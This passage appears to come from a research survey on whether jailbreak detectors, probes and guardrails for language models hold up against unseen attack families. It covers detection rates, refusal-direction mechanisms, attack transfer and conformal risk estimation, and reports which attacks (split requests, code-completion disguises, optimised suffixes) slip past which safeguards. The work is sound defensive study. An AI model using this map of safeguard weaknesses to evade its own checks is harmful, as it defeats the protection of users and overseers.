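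Fomin also looked for features tied to particular datasets. The method was to break the activations down into more interpretable features with a tool called a sparse autoencoder, then compare each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight after leaving out each dataset:

retention = the smallest value, over all left-out datasets, of (weight without that dataset) / (weight with all datasets).

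A feature that keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out has a retention near 1. Fomin labelled a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, as it was for 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%). This share depends heavily on the cutoff, falling to 14% at 0.3 and rising to 56% at 0.7.

Fomin's own test doesn't support the idea that the shortcuts caused the drop in AUC. Removing all 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its data source didn't close the gap either. Pooling could explain a little of the drop, since the scores for different datasets come from separately trained classifiers and may not be on quite the same scale. But accuracy on individual datasets, which doesn't depend on pooling scores, fell as well.

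The size of the loss varies across other studies. At the extreme, *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar data lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. A probe that loses 99 points gets nearly every answer wrong, which could happen if, for example, all the test prompts were malicious and the probe labelled nearly all of them benign.

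David and Fomin (2026) also left out whole datasets in *Prompted to Discriminate*, using 13 benchmarks and three models, and got more encouraging results. They followed the user's prompt with a short instruction asking the model to classify it, then applied the probe at the end of that instruction. This raised the average AUC on unfamiliar datasets by up to about 4 points. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking whether the prompt was malicious. In a separate analysis of transfer between sources, the instruction raised one model's AUC from 0.74 to 0.93, while the other two already had AUCs of 0.93 and 0.96 without it. The size of the loss therefore depends on the model and on how the probe is set up, and adding a short instruction can recover some of it.

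### Why a small fall in AUC can mean many more missed attacks

The fall in AUC from 0.996 to 0.912 may be more serious than it sounds, because AUC averages over every possible alarm threshold, including ones that would block a large share of ordinary users. Someone who runs a detector has to choose one threshold, usually one that keeps false alarms rare.

Suppose the scores of benign prompts follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of attacks follow the same curve shifted up by d. Then

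AUC = Φ(d/√2), share of attacks detected = Φ(d − t),

where t is the threshold and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. An AUC of 0.996 corresponds to d = 3.75, and an AUC of 0.912 to d = 1.91. A threshold of 1.64 flags 5% of benign prompts and one of 2.33 flags 1%.

| Benign prompts flagged | Attacks missed at AUC 0.996 | Attacks missed at AUC 0.912 |
|---|---|---|
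| 5% | 1.8% | 39% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 66% |

At the stricter threshold, then, the number of missed attacks per thousand rises from 77 to 660. Fomin's measurements on left-out datasets roughly match this calculation. At a threshold that flagged 3.7% of benign prompts, the probe caught 59.5% of jailbreaks, compared with the roughly 55% predicted by the normal curves.

Real scores don't have to follow normal curves, and detectors can perform much worse when they don't. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, on four models and twelve jailbreak families. One detector had an AUC of 0.918 on a family of attacks that combine a template with an optimised suffix. With the threshold set to allow about 5% false alarms, it caught 0.2% of these attacks. The normal-curve calculation would have predicted that it caught more than half.

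If every attack scores higher than 92% of benign prompts and lower than the other 8%, the AUC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags only the top 5% of benign prompts catches no attacks. The same detector came close to this on Llama-2, where detection of that family rose from 11.4% to 100% as the share of benign prompts flagged rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model, at least one sizeable family had an AUC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20%.

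Tehabsim and colleagues tried adding examples of the missed suffix attacks to the detector's reference data. On Llama-3, this raised detection of suffix attacks from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to between 72.7% and 76.2%, depending on the version of the examples they added. On Mistral, average detection of the other families fell from 47.2% to between 9.5% and 13.8%, and detection of suffix attacks also got worse. A developer who updates a detector after a new attack can't assume that its measured accuracy on older attacks still holds.

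The threshold can also stop working because ordinary prompts change. With its threshold set to flag 5% of prompts from a curated dataset, the same detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of prompts from real users, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold on real traffic brought false alarms back to near 5%, but the detector then missed more attacks.

### Guardrails on different kinds of attack

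Ready-made guardrails also have very uneven results. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Prompt Guard let through none of 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet and 8% of optimised-suffix attacks, but 94% of attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. WildGuard, a larger classifier, let through 2% of the suffix attacks when screening prompts, but 50% of the split requests, 80% of the Bengali requests and 98% of the X-Teaming conversations.

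Fomin similarly found that different guardrails worked better against different attacks. Llama Guard, another classifier from Meta, caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but 28.9% of jailbreaks. Prompt Guard's second version caught 36.7% of the plain requests, 48.5% of the jailbreaks and every attempt to extract hidden instructions.

This spread doesn't measure how well the guardrails perform on new attack families, because Wang and colleagues tested the guardrails as they were and didn't control which attacks their developers had trained on. Prompt Guard may have done well on the internet jailbreaks because it had trained on similar ones, or because those jailbreaks are easy to recognise. A leave-one-family-out test would distinguish between these explanations by comparing versions of the guardrail trained with and without that family.

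Newly written prompts avoid part of this problem, because no guardrail can have been trained on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guardrails on prompts from public benchmarks and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best overall accuracy, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. A guardrail from IBM had the smallest drop, at 6.5 percentage points.

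Young suggests that the guardrails may have trained on some of the public benchmarks, which would inflate their scores there. But the new prompts may also have been harder. About half of them presented harmful requests as research or business tasks, which could fool a guardrail even if such prompts were common in its training data. The study used only 145 prompts and didn't test versions of the guardrails trained on this style, so its results can't show how much of the 57-point fall came from novelty.

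### Defences that did carry over

Some defences get very good results on attack methods left out of training. The clearest example is *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which was tested on five models. It leaves the model's weights unchanged. It selects 20% of the attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text, and learns to turn each one's output up or down depending on the prompt. Training used only 30 examples, 15 harmful and 15 benign.

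In the main experiment, the harmful training examples were plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and optimised suffixes. The defended models rejected an average of 96.58% of attacks across nine test sets. When the researchers retrained the defence using plain harmful requests alone, with no jailbreaks, the average was 96.44%. Training only on human-written jailbreaks gave 98.32%, and training only on optimised suffixes gave 97.18%. Leaving out two of the three types therefore changed the average by less than two percentage points, and in two of the three cases the average rose slightly.

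These are rejection rates for the whole defended model, so they are much closer to a failure rate than a detector's accuracy is. Without the defence, the models rejected 71.2% of the same attacks. With training on plain requests only, the defence cut the share of attacks not rejected from 28.8% to about 3.6%, a reduction of 88%.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports even better results on a related problem, attacks that try to make a model reveal the hidden instructions its developer gave it. The detector was tested on four attack families, each left out of both training and validation in turn. It caught 99.98% of the attacks on average with no false alarms, so new families seem to have posed almost no difficulty on this task.

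### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. The study by Tehabsim and colleagues happens to include a detector that makes a useful comparison with AttentionSwitch, because its malicious training examples came from collections of harmful requests rather than from the jailbreak families in the test. It caught between 40% and 71% of jailbreaks, depending on the model, at a false-alarm budget of 5%. That is far below 96%, but the detector gets no credit for attacks that the model would have refused anyway, and AttentionSwitch does. The 88% reduction in unrejected attacks is the fairer figure to compare, and it is still clearly better. (The models and attacks also differed, so even this comparison is loose.)

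Some held-out families are also closer to the training data than others. Six of the nine test sets for AttentionSwitch contain token strings found by automated search, and a defence that stops one such method will plausibly stop the others. *Guarding the Guardrails* groups jailbreaks by mechanism, into families such as impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation. Leaving out all impersonation would be a harder test than leaving out one of six search methods. The leakage attacks are similar in a different way, since they all have the same goal.

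But similarity to the training examples can't fully explain AttentionSwitch's results. Two of the test sets, the human-written jailbreaks and the PAIR attacks, were written in ordinary prose. In PAIR, one language model rewrites a request until another answers it. Without the defence, the five models rejected an average of 57% of the human-written jailbreaks and 49% of the PAIR attacks. With the defence trained only on plain requests, they rejected an average of 94% of each. The lowest rate for any one model was 85%, on the PAIR attacks. I think this is good evidence that a defence can carry over to attacks that look very different from its training examples, though the mechanism is still unknown.

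The test attacks were also static, meaning nobody had developed them against the defence. Obidov and colleagues also ran suffix search and PAIR directly against the defended models, with the defence again trained on plain requests. The average rejection rate was 85.2%, compared with 94.7% for the static versions of the same two methods, so the share of attacks not rejected rose from about 5% to about 15%. A small loss on held-out families doesn't imply a small loss against an adaptive attacker, and Fomin makes the same point about left-out datasets.

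A defence can also do well on every new family of attacks by refusing too much. Obidov and colleagues compared AttentionSwitch with ordinary safety fine-tuning on the same 30 examples. The fine-tuned models rejected 96.1% of attacks but gave helpful answers to only 24.6% of ordinary requests, so over-refusal explains their result, which is weak evidence of resistance to unfamiliar attacks. Models using AttentionSwitch trained on plain requests gave helpful answers to 98.5% of ordinary requests. They wrongly refused 10.3% of harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about how to shoot a goal in football, compared with 8.6% for the undefended models, so over-refusal explains little of AttentionSwitch's success.

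Even the best of these results cover few attack families. If all six search methods count as one family, the version of AttentionSwitch trained on plain requests was tested on three unfamiliar families and performed reasonably well on each. Even under the generous assumption that those three were a random sample of all the families it might ever face, the zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper bound of 63% on the share of families that would defeat it. For the leakage detector, which was tested on four families, the bound is 53%.

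## Why some jailbreaks resemble earlier ones

Results on old attack families can help predict how often a new one will succeed only if the families share something that affects their success rates. A new jailbreak might combine techniques from earlier ones, or it might weaken the model's refusals in the same way even though its prompt looks very different.

Some researchers think most jailbreaks share a few underlying mechanisms. Dabas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new attacks largely recombine skills from old ones. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* that very different attacks all work by suppressing the same signal inside the model. The rival hypothesis is that each family of jailbreaks exploits something different. Kirch and colleagues tend toward this view because their probes often did worse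 than guessing on a jailbreak method they hadn't been trained on.

### Rebuilding new attacks from old techniques

Dabas and colleagues used an automated pipeline to extract 16,901 techniques from 32 papers on jailbreaks and compress them to about 397 basic elements. They then tried to rebuild attacks from after 15 August 2024 using elements from before that date, and typically needed only five to seven for each attack. As they added more of the earlier techniques, a score for how well the elements explained the later attacks rose and then levelled off, as we would expect if most of the basic elements had already appeared in print.

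If new attacks are recombinations, training a model on many combinations of elements instead of on particular attacks should help. Dabas and colleagues tried this and found that it made models substantially more resistant to attacks left out of training, including multi-turn attacks, with little over-refusal. The variety of elements mattered, not just the amount of data. This is better evidence for the hypothesis than the reconstructions, because it depends on whether attacks succeed and not on whether someone can describe them.

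A new jailbreak can consist entirely of old elements and still have a success rate that is hard to predict. There are about five trillion ways to choose six elements from 397, and some combinations work far better than others. Suppose a guardrail and the model's own refusals each stop 95% of ordinary harmful requests, independently of each other. One technique gets past the guardrail 90% of the time but doesn't affect the refusals, and another gets past the refusals 90% of the time but doesn't affect the guardrail. Each technique alone succeeds on 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% of attempts, but the two together succeed on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. A developer who tested them only separately could miss the risk of combining them.

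For the safety organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested how much the combination of techniques matters (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They gathered 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, which can be combined into over 100 million distinct attacks. They ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts built from the same techniques. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of the expert ones. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. None of the 1,500 combinations was universal against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

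The random combinations did predict where Grok and Gemini were weak. When the ten pairings of these two models with the five areas are ranked by average attack success rate, the order is nearly the same for random and expert attacks (a rank correlation of 0.93). So attacks built from old elements may show which areas need work, even when their success rates are a poor estimate of how often a skilled attacker will succeed.

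Human attackers also often combine techniques. Most dialogues in the contest that *Guarding the Guardrails* describes mixed several. One well-known type of prompt pairs a fictional frame with instructions that conflict with the model's safety rules. It succeeded in 7 of 22 cases (32%), compared with 15.1% and 11.9% for the two families it draws on. With only 22 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 55%, so the higher rate could be due to chance.

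The 32 papers are also a selected sample. Researchers tend to publish attacks that work, and they often build on one another's papers, which would make later published attacks resemble earlier ones. Methods that people keep secret aren't in the sample. The levelling off in the explanatory score therefore suggests that more papers of the same kind would add little, but unpublished attacks could still contain new elements. The MLCommons benchmark has a similar limitation, since Maple and colleagues took its attacks from papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions and chose not to develop new ones.

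### A shared signal inside the model

Attacks that look unrelated on the page might still do the same thing to the model. As a model reads a prompt, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction among these activations largely controls whether a chat model refuses. Yu and colleagues call it the refusal feature and compute it as

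refusal feature = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests.

Removing this feature makes a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

Yu and colleagues studied four kinds of attack on three small models: optimised suffixes, rewriting by another language model, a genetic algorithm that mutates prompts, and templates written by people. They measured how the successful attacks of each kind shifted the models' activations. All four kinds pushed the activations away from the refusal feature, much more than chance would explain. The researchers then reran the successful attacks while holding the refusal feature at its average value for the plain harmful requests, and almost all of them failed.

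The experiment is strong evidence that these attacks need to suppress the refusal feature, but they may suppress it in different ways. If the feature is one of the last steps before a refusal, restoring it would block nearly any attack, however the attack had manipulated the earlier steps. A new attack's success rate depends on how well it manipulates those earlier steps, which could differ between attack families.

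The researchers also built a defence on this finding. They trained the models to refuse harmful requests while the refusal feature was sometimes missing, so that the models would learn to rely on other cues. They didn't run any of the four attacks during training, yet the attack success rate on 400 requests fell in all twelve combinations of attack and model. On Mistral-7B, the average across the four attacks fell from 71% to 18%.

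The size of the improvement was much less consistent. The success rate of human-written templates fell to 9% of its original value on Mistral-7B but only to 78% on Llama-3-8B, where the templates had rarely worked before. Some of the suffix attacks that still worked made the model switch to Italian or slang, unlike the text Yu and colleagues used to compute the refusal feature.

An earlier study had also found signs of a shared mechanism. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, computed the average shift in activations that each type of jailbreak caused. They then subtracted one type's shift while the model answered successful jailbreaks of the same and other types. Whichever type's shift they subtracted, at most 14% of the jailbreaks still worked on average. When they subtracted a random shift of the same size, 57% to 71% still worked, depending on the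 model.

However, Ball and colleagues left out two encoding attacks from the collection they drew on, and encodings are among the most likely exceptions. They also found that although effective jailbreaks usually made a request seem less harmful to the model, the size of this effect was not clearly related to how often the jailbreak worked. So even if two attacks share a mechanism, measuring how strongly a new one triggers it may not be enough to predict its success rate.

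### An attack that doesn't fit the pattern

*HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) separately measured two signals that the refusal feature tends to combine: whether a model recognised a request as harmful and whether it was preparing to refuse. A persona attack left the first signal in place and suppressed the second. PAIR, the rewriting attack, did the reverse. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a code-completion task, suppressed both, so the prompt looked much like a harmless one to the model.

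HARC trains a model so that both signals rise together on harmful requests. The harmful training examples were plain requests, so all four attacks in the main test were unfamiliar. The table shows the share of answers that a judge labelled harmful.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after | Qwen-2.5-7B before | Qwen-2.5-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 47.0% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 14.0% |
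| Persuasion | 65.5% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 4.0% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 24.5% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| Code completion (CodeAttack) | 35.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 34.0% |

HARC nearly eliminated two of the attacks and greatly reduced a third, but it barely affected CodeAttack. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC strengthens an existing warning signal, and code prompts produce almost none. Ordinary refusal training on the same data did even worse against CodeAttack, raising its success rate to 45.5% on Llama and 50.5% on Qwen. The gap persisted in the larger Llama-3.1-70B, where HARC cut the success rates of the other three attacks to below 1% but lowered CodeAttack's only from 68.8% to 24.2%.

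This suggests that a model's remaining weaknesses may become less alike as its defences improve. Before HARC, CodeAttack's success rate was below the average of the other three attacks on both models. Afterwards, it was about eleven times their average on Llama and five times on Qwen. If a developer fixes the weaknesses that most attacks exploit, the attacks that still work will tend to be those that work differently.

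The refusal signal may also have several parts. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, such as refusing to help with a crime or declining a question that lacks necessary details. The directions were clearly different, but strengthening any of them raised refusals in much the same way. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in several other categories. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core, with additional features for particular topics and styles.

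*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that many directions can control refusal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a model to refuse through several directions that work independently. Jailbreaks weakened the first five directions by 10% to 58% but did not suppress all the directions at once. How much jailbreaks have in common therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model, and can change from one version to the next.

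### Transfer between models is a different question

Researchers also say an attack "transfers" when it works on one model and then on another. In a table of success rates with a row for each attack method and a column for each model, predicting transfer between models means filling a gap in a row that already has results for other models. Predicting transfer between methods means filling in a whole new row, so success at the first task doesn't imply success at the second.

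Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 33 attacks on 20 models with downloadable weights. They applied each attack to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to every prompt from every model. Their first predictor of whether a jailbreak transfers to another model is its strength on the original model, meaning the average harmfulness score of that model's ten answers. The second is how similarly the two models represent ordinary prompts. To measure this, they found the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts in each model's activations and calculated how much the two sets of neighbours overlapped.

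When two models were similar, a jailbreak's strength on one better predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues then made models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the imitating model's own refusals so that it would stay safe. In one of three pairs, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model worked better on the model it imitated after this training, even though the training included none of the imitated model's answers to harmful requests.

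This is fairly good causal evidence, but the comparison was with the same model before training, so some other effect of the extra training, rather than similarity, could have caused the improvement. A stricter test would also train a copy to imitate an unrelated third model.

Some kinds of attack transfer between models much better than others. The later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that persona attacks transfer far more often than ciphers. It proposes that this is because models represent natural language in similar ways, while ciphers rely on quirks of individual models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that attacks which directly manipulate a model's internal representations can jailbreak that model but fail to transfer to others.

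If one model's results can help predict another's, a developer may not need to run a full test on every new model. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* describes a method that sends a new model a few prompts and finds the older models that gave the most similar answers. It then combines their known success rates with the new model's results on those prompts. In tests on 79 models, the best version used five prompts, and its estimates differed from the success rate on all 2,622 prompts by an average of 10.8 percentage points. With 50 prompts, the method was very good at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of models.

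Using the older models helps most when the developer can send only a few prompts. Compared with counting successes on the same prompts, it reduced the average error by about 5 points with five prompts but by only 0.3 points with 50. Harmless prompts worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones, so the method seems to measure a general tendency to comply.

The prompts all came from one benchmark, and the study grouped them by type of harm, such as adult content, rather than by attack technique. It therefore can't show whether a model that resists today's techniques will resist a new one. Even for familiar attacks, a result may not hold for a different configuration. When the researchers gave one small model 100 different sets of standing instructions, the attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%.

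### Predictions for an unseen family

The two hypotheses predict different results for a defence against attacks it wasn't trained on. If jailbreaks share a mechanism, a defence that blocks 90% of otherwise successful attacks from known families should block roughly 90% from a new family. If each family exploits a different weakness, the new family should succeed about as often as it would have without the defence.

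The HARC results on Llama-3.1-8B allow a rough test of the two hypotheses. After training, PAIR, persuasion and nested scenes kept an average of 6% of their original success rates. If CodeAttack kept the same proportion, as the shared-mechanism hypothesis predicts, its success rate would be about 2%. The separate-mechanism hypothesis predicts 35%, and the actual rate was 29%. We can test persuasion the same way. The other three attacks kept an average of 33% of their success rates, so the shared-mechanism hypothesis predicts 22% for persuasion, while the separate-mechanism hypothesis predicts 65.5%. The actual rate was 1%, which is much closer to the shared-mechanism prediction. The better hypothesis therefore depends on the attack, and attacks in ordinary language seem to share more with one another than with attacks that disguise the request as code.

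A developer usually won't know which kind of attack will come next. Suppose a new family of attacks would succeed on 40% of attempts against an undefended model, and the defence has removed 90% of successes for known families. The new family's success rate against the defended model would be 4% under the shared-mechanism hypothesis and 40% under the separate-mechanism hypothesis. A developer who gives the shared-mechanism hypothesis a 75% probability should expect a rate of 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 40% = 13%. More than three quarters of that figure comes from the hypothesis the developer considers less likely, and the 40% is a guess until someone has tried the new attack.

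## Reweighting old attack data with weighted conformal prediction

Nobody can be sure in advance how well an untried attack will work, but developers may be able to correct their risk estimates when attackers keep using known methods in new proportions. Weighted conformal prediction does this by counting some old results more heavily than others. Its mathematical guarantee depends on assumptions that attackers can easily break.

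### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds an error margin to any prediction, however accurate the predictor is. Suppose a judge rates the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 10, and a developer uses a small model to predict that rating from the prompt. Some predictions are too low, so the developer wants to add a margin that makes them at least as high as the judge's rating 90% of the time.

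Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the standard method, called split conformal prediction because it splits the data in two. The developer trains the guessing model on one part and keeps the other part as the calibration set. For each calibration attack they compute a score, which here is the judge's rating minus the guess. They then sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position

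(1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up,

where α is the error rate they will accept. This score is the margin. For each new attack, they predict that the rating will be no higher than the guess plus the margin.

With 99 calibration attacks and an α of 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest score. If the old and new attacks are exchangeable, the new attack's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are ranked. It falls within the margin if it takes one of the first 90 places, so the coverage is 90%. Poor guesses don't change the coverage, but they lead to a large margin, which makes the prediction not very useful. With fewer than nine calibration attacks, the required position is higher than the number of calibration scores, so the developer can only conclude that the rating could be anything.

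The 90% coverage is an average over all attacks. If a tenth of them use role-play, the prediction could be wrong for every role-play attack and right for all the others, and coverage would still be 90%.

### Adding weights

Suppose the rating exceeds the predicted limit for 5% of plain harmful requests and 55% of role-play attacks. When a tenth of attacks are role-play, the overall error rate is 10%, as intended. If role-play grows to half of all attacks, the error rate rises to 30%, even though neither percentage has changed. The margin is too small because the calibration set contained too many plain requests, which have low scores.

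Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to correct the margin using the likelihood ratio. Let w(x) be how much more common an input x is in new traffic than in the calibration set. Calibration attack i then gets the weight

p(i) = w(x_i) / [w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x_new)],

and the new attack gets w(x_new) divided by the same total. The margin is now the smallest number t for which the calibration attacks with scores up to t have a combined weight of at least 1 − α. Nobody knows the new attack's score yet, so the method treats it as infinite. If all the weights are equal, this reduces to the ordinary method.

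An example with two attacks shows why the weights work. Suppose 90% of calibration attacks were plain requests and 10% were role-play, while new traffic is split evenly. We draw one attack from each set and get one plain request and one role-play attack, but we don't know which came from where. The chance of drawing a plain calibration attack and a new role-play attack is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, so the odds are nine to one that the role-play attack is the new one. The weights are the likelihood ratios, which are 0.5/0.1 = 5 for role-play and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556 for plain requests, and the ratio between them is also nine to one.

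The same reasoning works for a bag of n + 1 attacks, one of which is new. Under exchangeability, each attack is equally likely to be the new one. After the shift, the chance that a given attack is the new one is proportional to its likelihood ratio, which serves as its weight. A margin that is large enough for attacks with 90% of the total weight is therefore large enough for the new attack with probability 90%.

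The guarantee has three conditions. The change must be a covariate shift, meaning the chance of each outcome for a given input stays the same. The old and new input distributions must overlap, since otherwise some likelihood ratios would be infinite. The developer must also know the likelihood ratio, at least up to a constant factor, which cancels out of the formula.

In practice, developers have to estimate the ratio. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish calibration prompts from new ones. If the classifier gives a prompt probability p of being new, developers use the odds, p/(1 − p), as the estimate. This requires a sample of new prompts but no judged answers to them.

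Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, each described by five features. They aimed for 90% coverage and averaged results over 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary conformal prediction had 90.2% coverage without a shift, but this fell to 82.2% when they changed the mix of test cases. Weighting by the true likelihood ratio raised it to 90.8%, and weights from either of two classifiers gave 91.0%.

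These are good results, but the problem had only five features. Even so, in about 2% of cases, one of the classifiers gave a point a 100% probability of coming from the new data. This would have made the point's weight infinite, so the researchers had to cap the classifier's probabilities at 99%.

A large weight on the new attack can also make the prediction uninformative. Suppose 99 calibration attacks each have a weight of 1 and the new attack has a weight of w. The calibration attacks hold 99/(99 + w) of the total weight, which is at least 90% only if w is 11 or less. If w is above 11, the margin is infinite and the predicted range includes every possible rating. That range is right for an attack unlike nearly everything in the calibration set, but the developer gets it only if the estimated weight is high enough.

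### Correcting a failure rate

The same weights can correct an overall failure rate. Suppose a developer has tested a system on 1,000 attacks, with these results:

| Attack type | Calibration attacks | Failures | Share of new traffic | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 900 | 9 (1%) | 50% | 0.556 | 5 |
| Role-play | 100 | 20 (20%) | 50% | 5 | 100 |

The unweighted failure rate is 2.9%. The weighted rate is 10.5%, which is correct for an even mix of attacks that succeed 1% of the time and attacks that succeed 20% of the time.

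The cost is a less precise estimate, because half of the answer now depends on 100 results. An effective sample size can summarise this loss, as it did for prompts that share a template, but the formula for weighted data is different:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Here it is 1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²), or about 360.

In this example, even 360 is too optimistic. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 2.0 percentage points, the same as about 230 attacks drawn directly from new traffic would give. With 360 direct draws, the standard error would be 1.6 points. The formula uses only the weights, but here the attacks with large weights also have the most variable outcomes.

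*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) found the same problem with coverage. In three shifts with identical effective sample sizes, the variance of the coverage was more than twice as large when the extra weight fell on high scores as when it fell on low ones. Attackers will tend to move towards methods that work, so the extra weight will often fall on high scores. A developer who can collect and judge 230 recent attacks would do as well with them as with the 1,000 old ones, and wouldn't need a likelihood ratio.

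### A family with no calibration data

Now suppose a tenth of the traffic comes from an attack family that isn't in the calibration set, while the rest is still split evenly between plain requests and role-play. The known attacks contribute 0.9 × 10.5% = 9.45 percentage points and the new family contributes between 0 and 10, so the overall risk is between 9.45% and 19.45%.

No weighting can narrow this range, because every weighted estimate is an average of the 1,000 old outcomes, and those outcomes would be the same whether the new family always worked or never did. More old data would make the 9.45% more precise but wouldn't narrow the range either.

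The developer may not notice the new family. If the software that sorts attacks into families labels the new attacks as plain requests, the traffic will appear to be 55% plain and 45% role-play. The weighted estimate is then 9.55%, close to the bottom of the true range. The effective sample size rises to about 420, so by that measure the estimate looks better than before.

### What should count as the input?

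So far the input x has been the attack's family, but it could be the full text of the prompt or anything in between. The choices of x that keep the failure chance stable tend to eliminate overlap.

When the input is the full prompt, its chance of getting a harmful answer will be the same next month as it is today, as long as the model, its settings and the judge stay the same. But hardly any of next month's prompts will be in the calibration set, and nobody could estimate the likelihood ratio of a text that has appeared only once. This problem remains even if each new prompt arguably had some tiny chance of being in the set, which would formally satisfy the overlap condition.

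Using the family as the input makes overlap easy to check and the ratio easy to estimate, but the failure chance within a family can change, as in the earlier example of the invented letter code. Suppose the 100 role-play attacks in the example used two templates. Template A was tried 80 times and worked 4 times (5%), and template B was tried 20 times and worked 16 times (80%). If attackers use only B and role-play remains half of the traffic, the family weights still give an estimate of 10.5%, but the true failure rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 80% = 40.5%.

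Using the template as the input fixes this. Template B made up 2% of the calibration set and makes up 50% of new traffic, so each template B attack gets a weight of 25, and the weighted estimate is the correct 40.5%. But the effective sample size falls from 360 to 78, because half of the estimate depends on 20 attacks. And if attackers write a template C, the developer again has no data for it. Describing attacks in finer detail makes the failure chance for each kind more stable but leaves fewer calibration attacks of each kind.

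Tibshirani and colleagues discuss a related shortcut for inputs with many features. If a simple variable, such as a person's ancestry, drives the change in a complicated one, such as thousands of genetic measurements, weighting by the simple variable is enough. This works only if the complicated variable keeps the same distribution for each value of the simple one. For jailbreaks, attackers who use role-play would have to keep choosing the same role-play prompts in the same proportions. Attackers who share successful prompts and abandon failed ones will change those proportions.

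We can also estimate the weights from embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent prompts inside a model. An embedding contains much more information than a family label, and prompts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. But Fomin found that a classifier can often tell which dataset a prompt came from with very high accuracy. If the old and new prompts differ in formatting or length, the estimated weights may reflect those differences instead of the ones that affect risk.

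### Weights that collapsed on safety classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, June 2026) tested weights based on embeddings with four classifiers that screen prompts. The classifiers predicted whether a prompt was harmful, not whether a jailbreak would succeed. A prediction set could contain "harmful", "harmless", both or neither, and coverage was the share of prompts whose correct label was in the set.

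Leong computed the thresholds from 300 harmless prompts, aiming for 90% coverage. The test prompts after the shift were all harmful, with 200 each from public jailbreak collections, paraphrases of harmful requests, and requests with optimised suffixes. To estimate the weights, Leong trained a simple classifier to separate the old embeddings from the new ones, then limited each weight to between 0.1 and 10. The table shows coverage after each shift without and with the weights. These figures are calculated from the changes Leong reports. Before the shift, coverage was between 88% and 91.5%.

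| Safety classifier | Jailbreak collections | Paraphrases | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 82.5% → 98.5% | 39.5% → 78.5% | 58.5% → 60.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 79.0% → 81.0% | 36.5% → 37.0% | 90.0% → 90.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54.0% → 56.0% | 17.5% → 19.0% | 63.0% → 73.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 69.0% → 76.5% | 19.0% → 19.5% | 47.0% → 53.0% |

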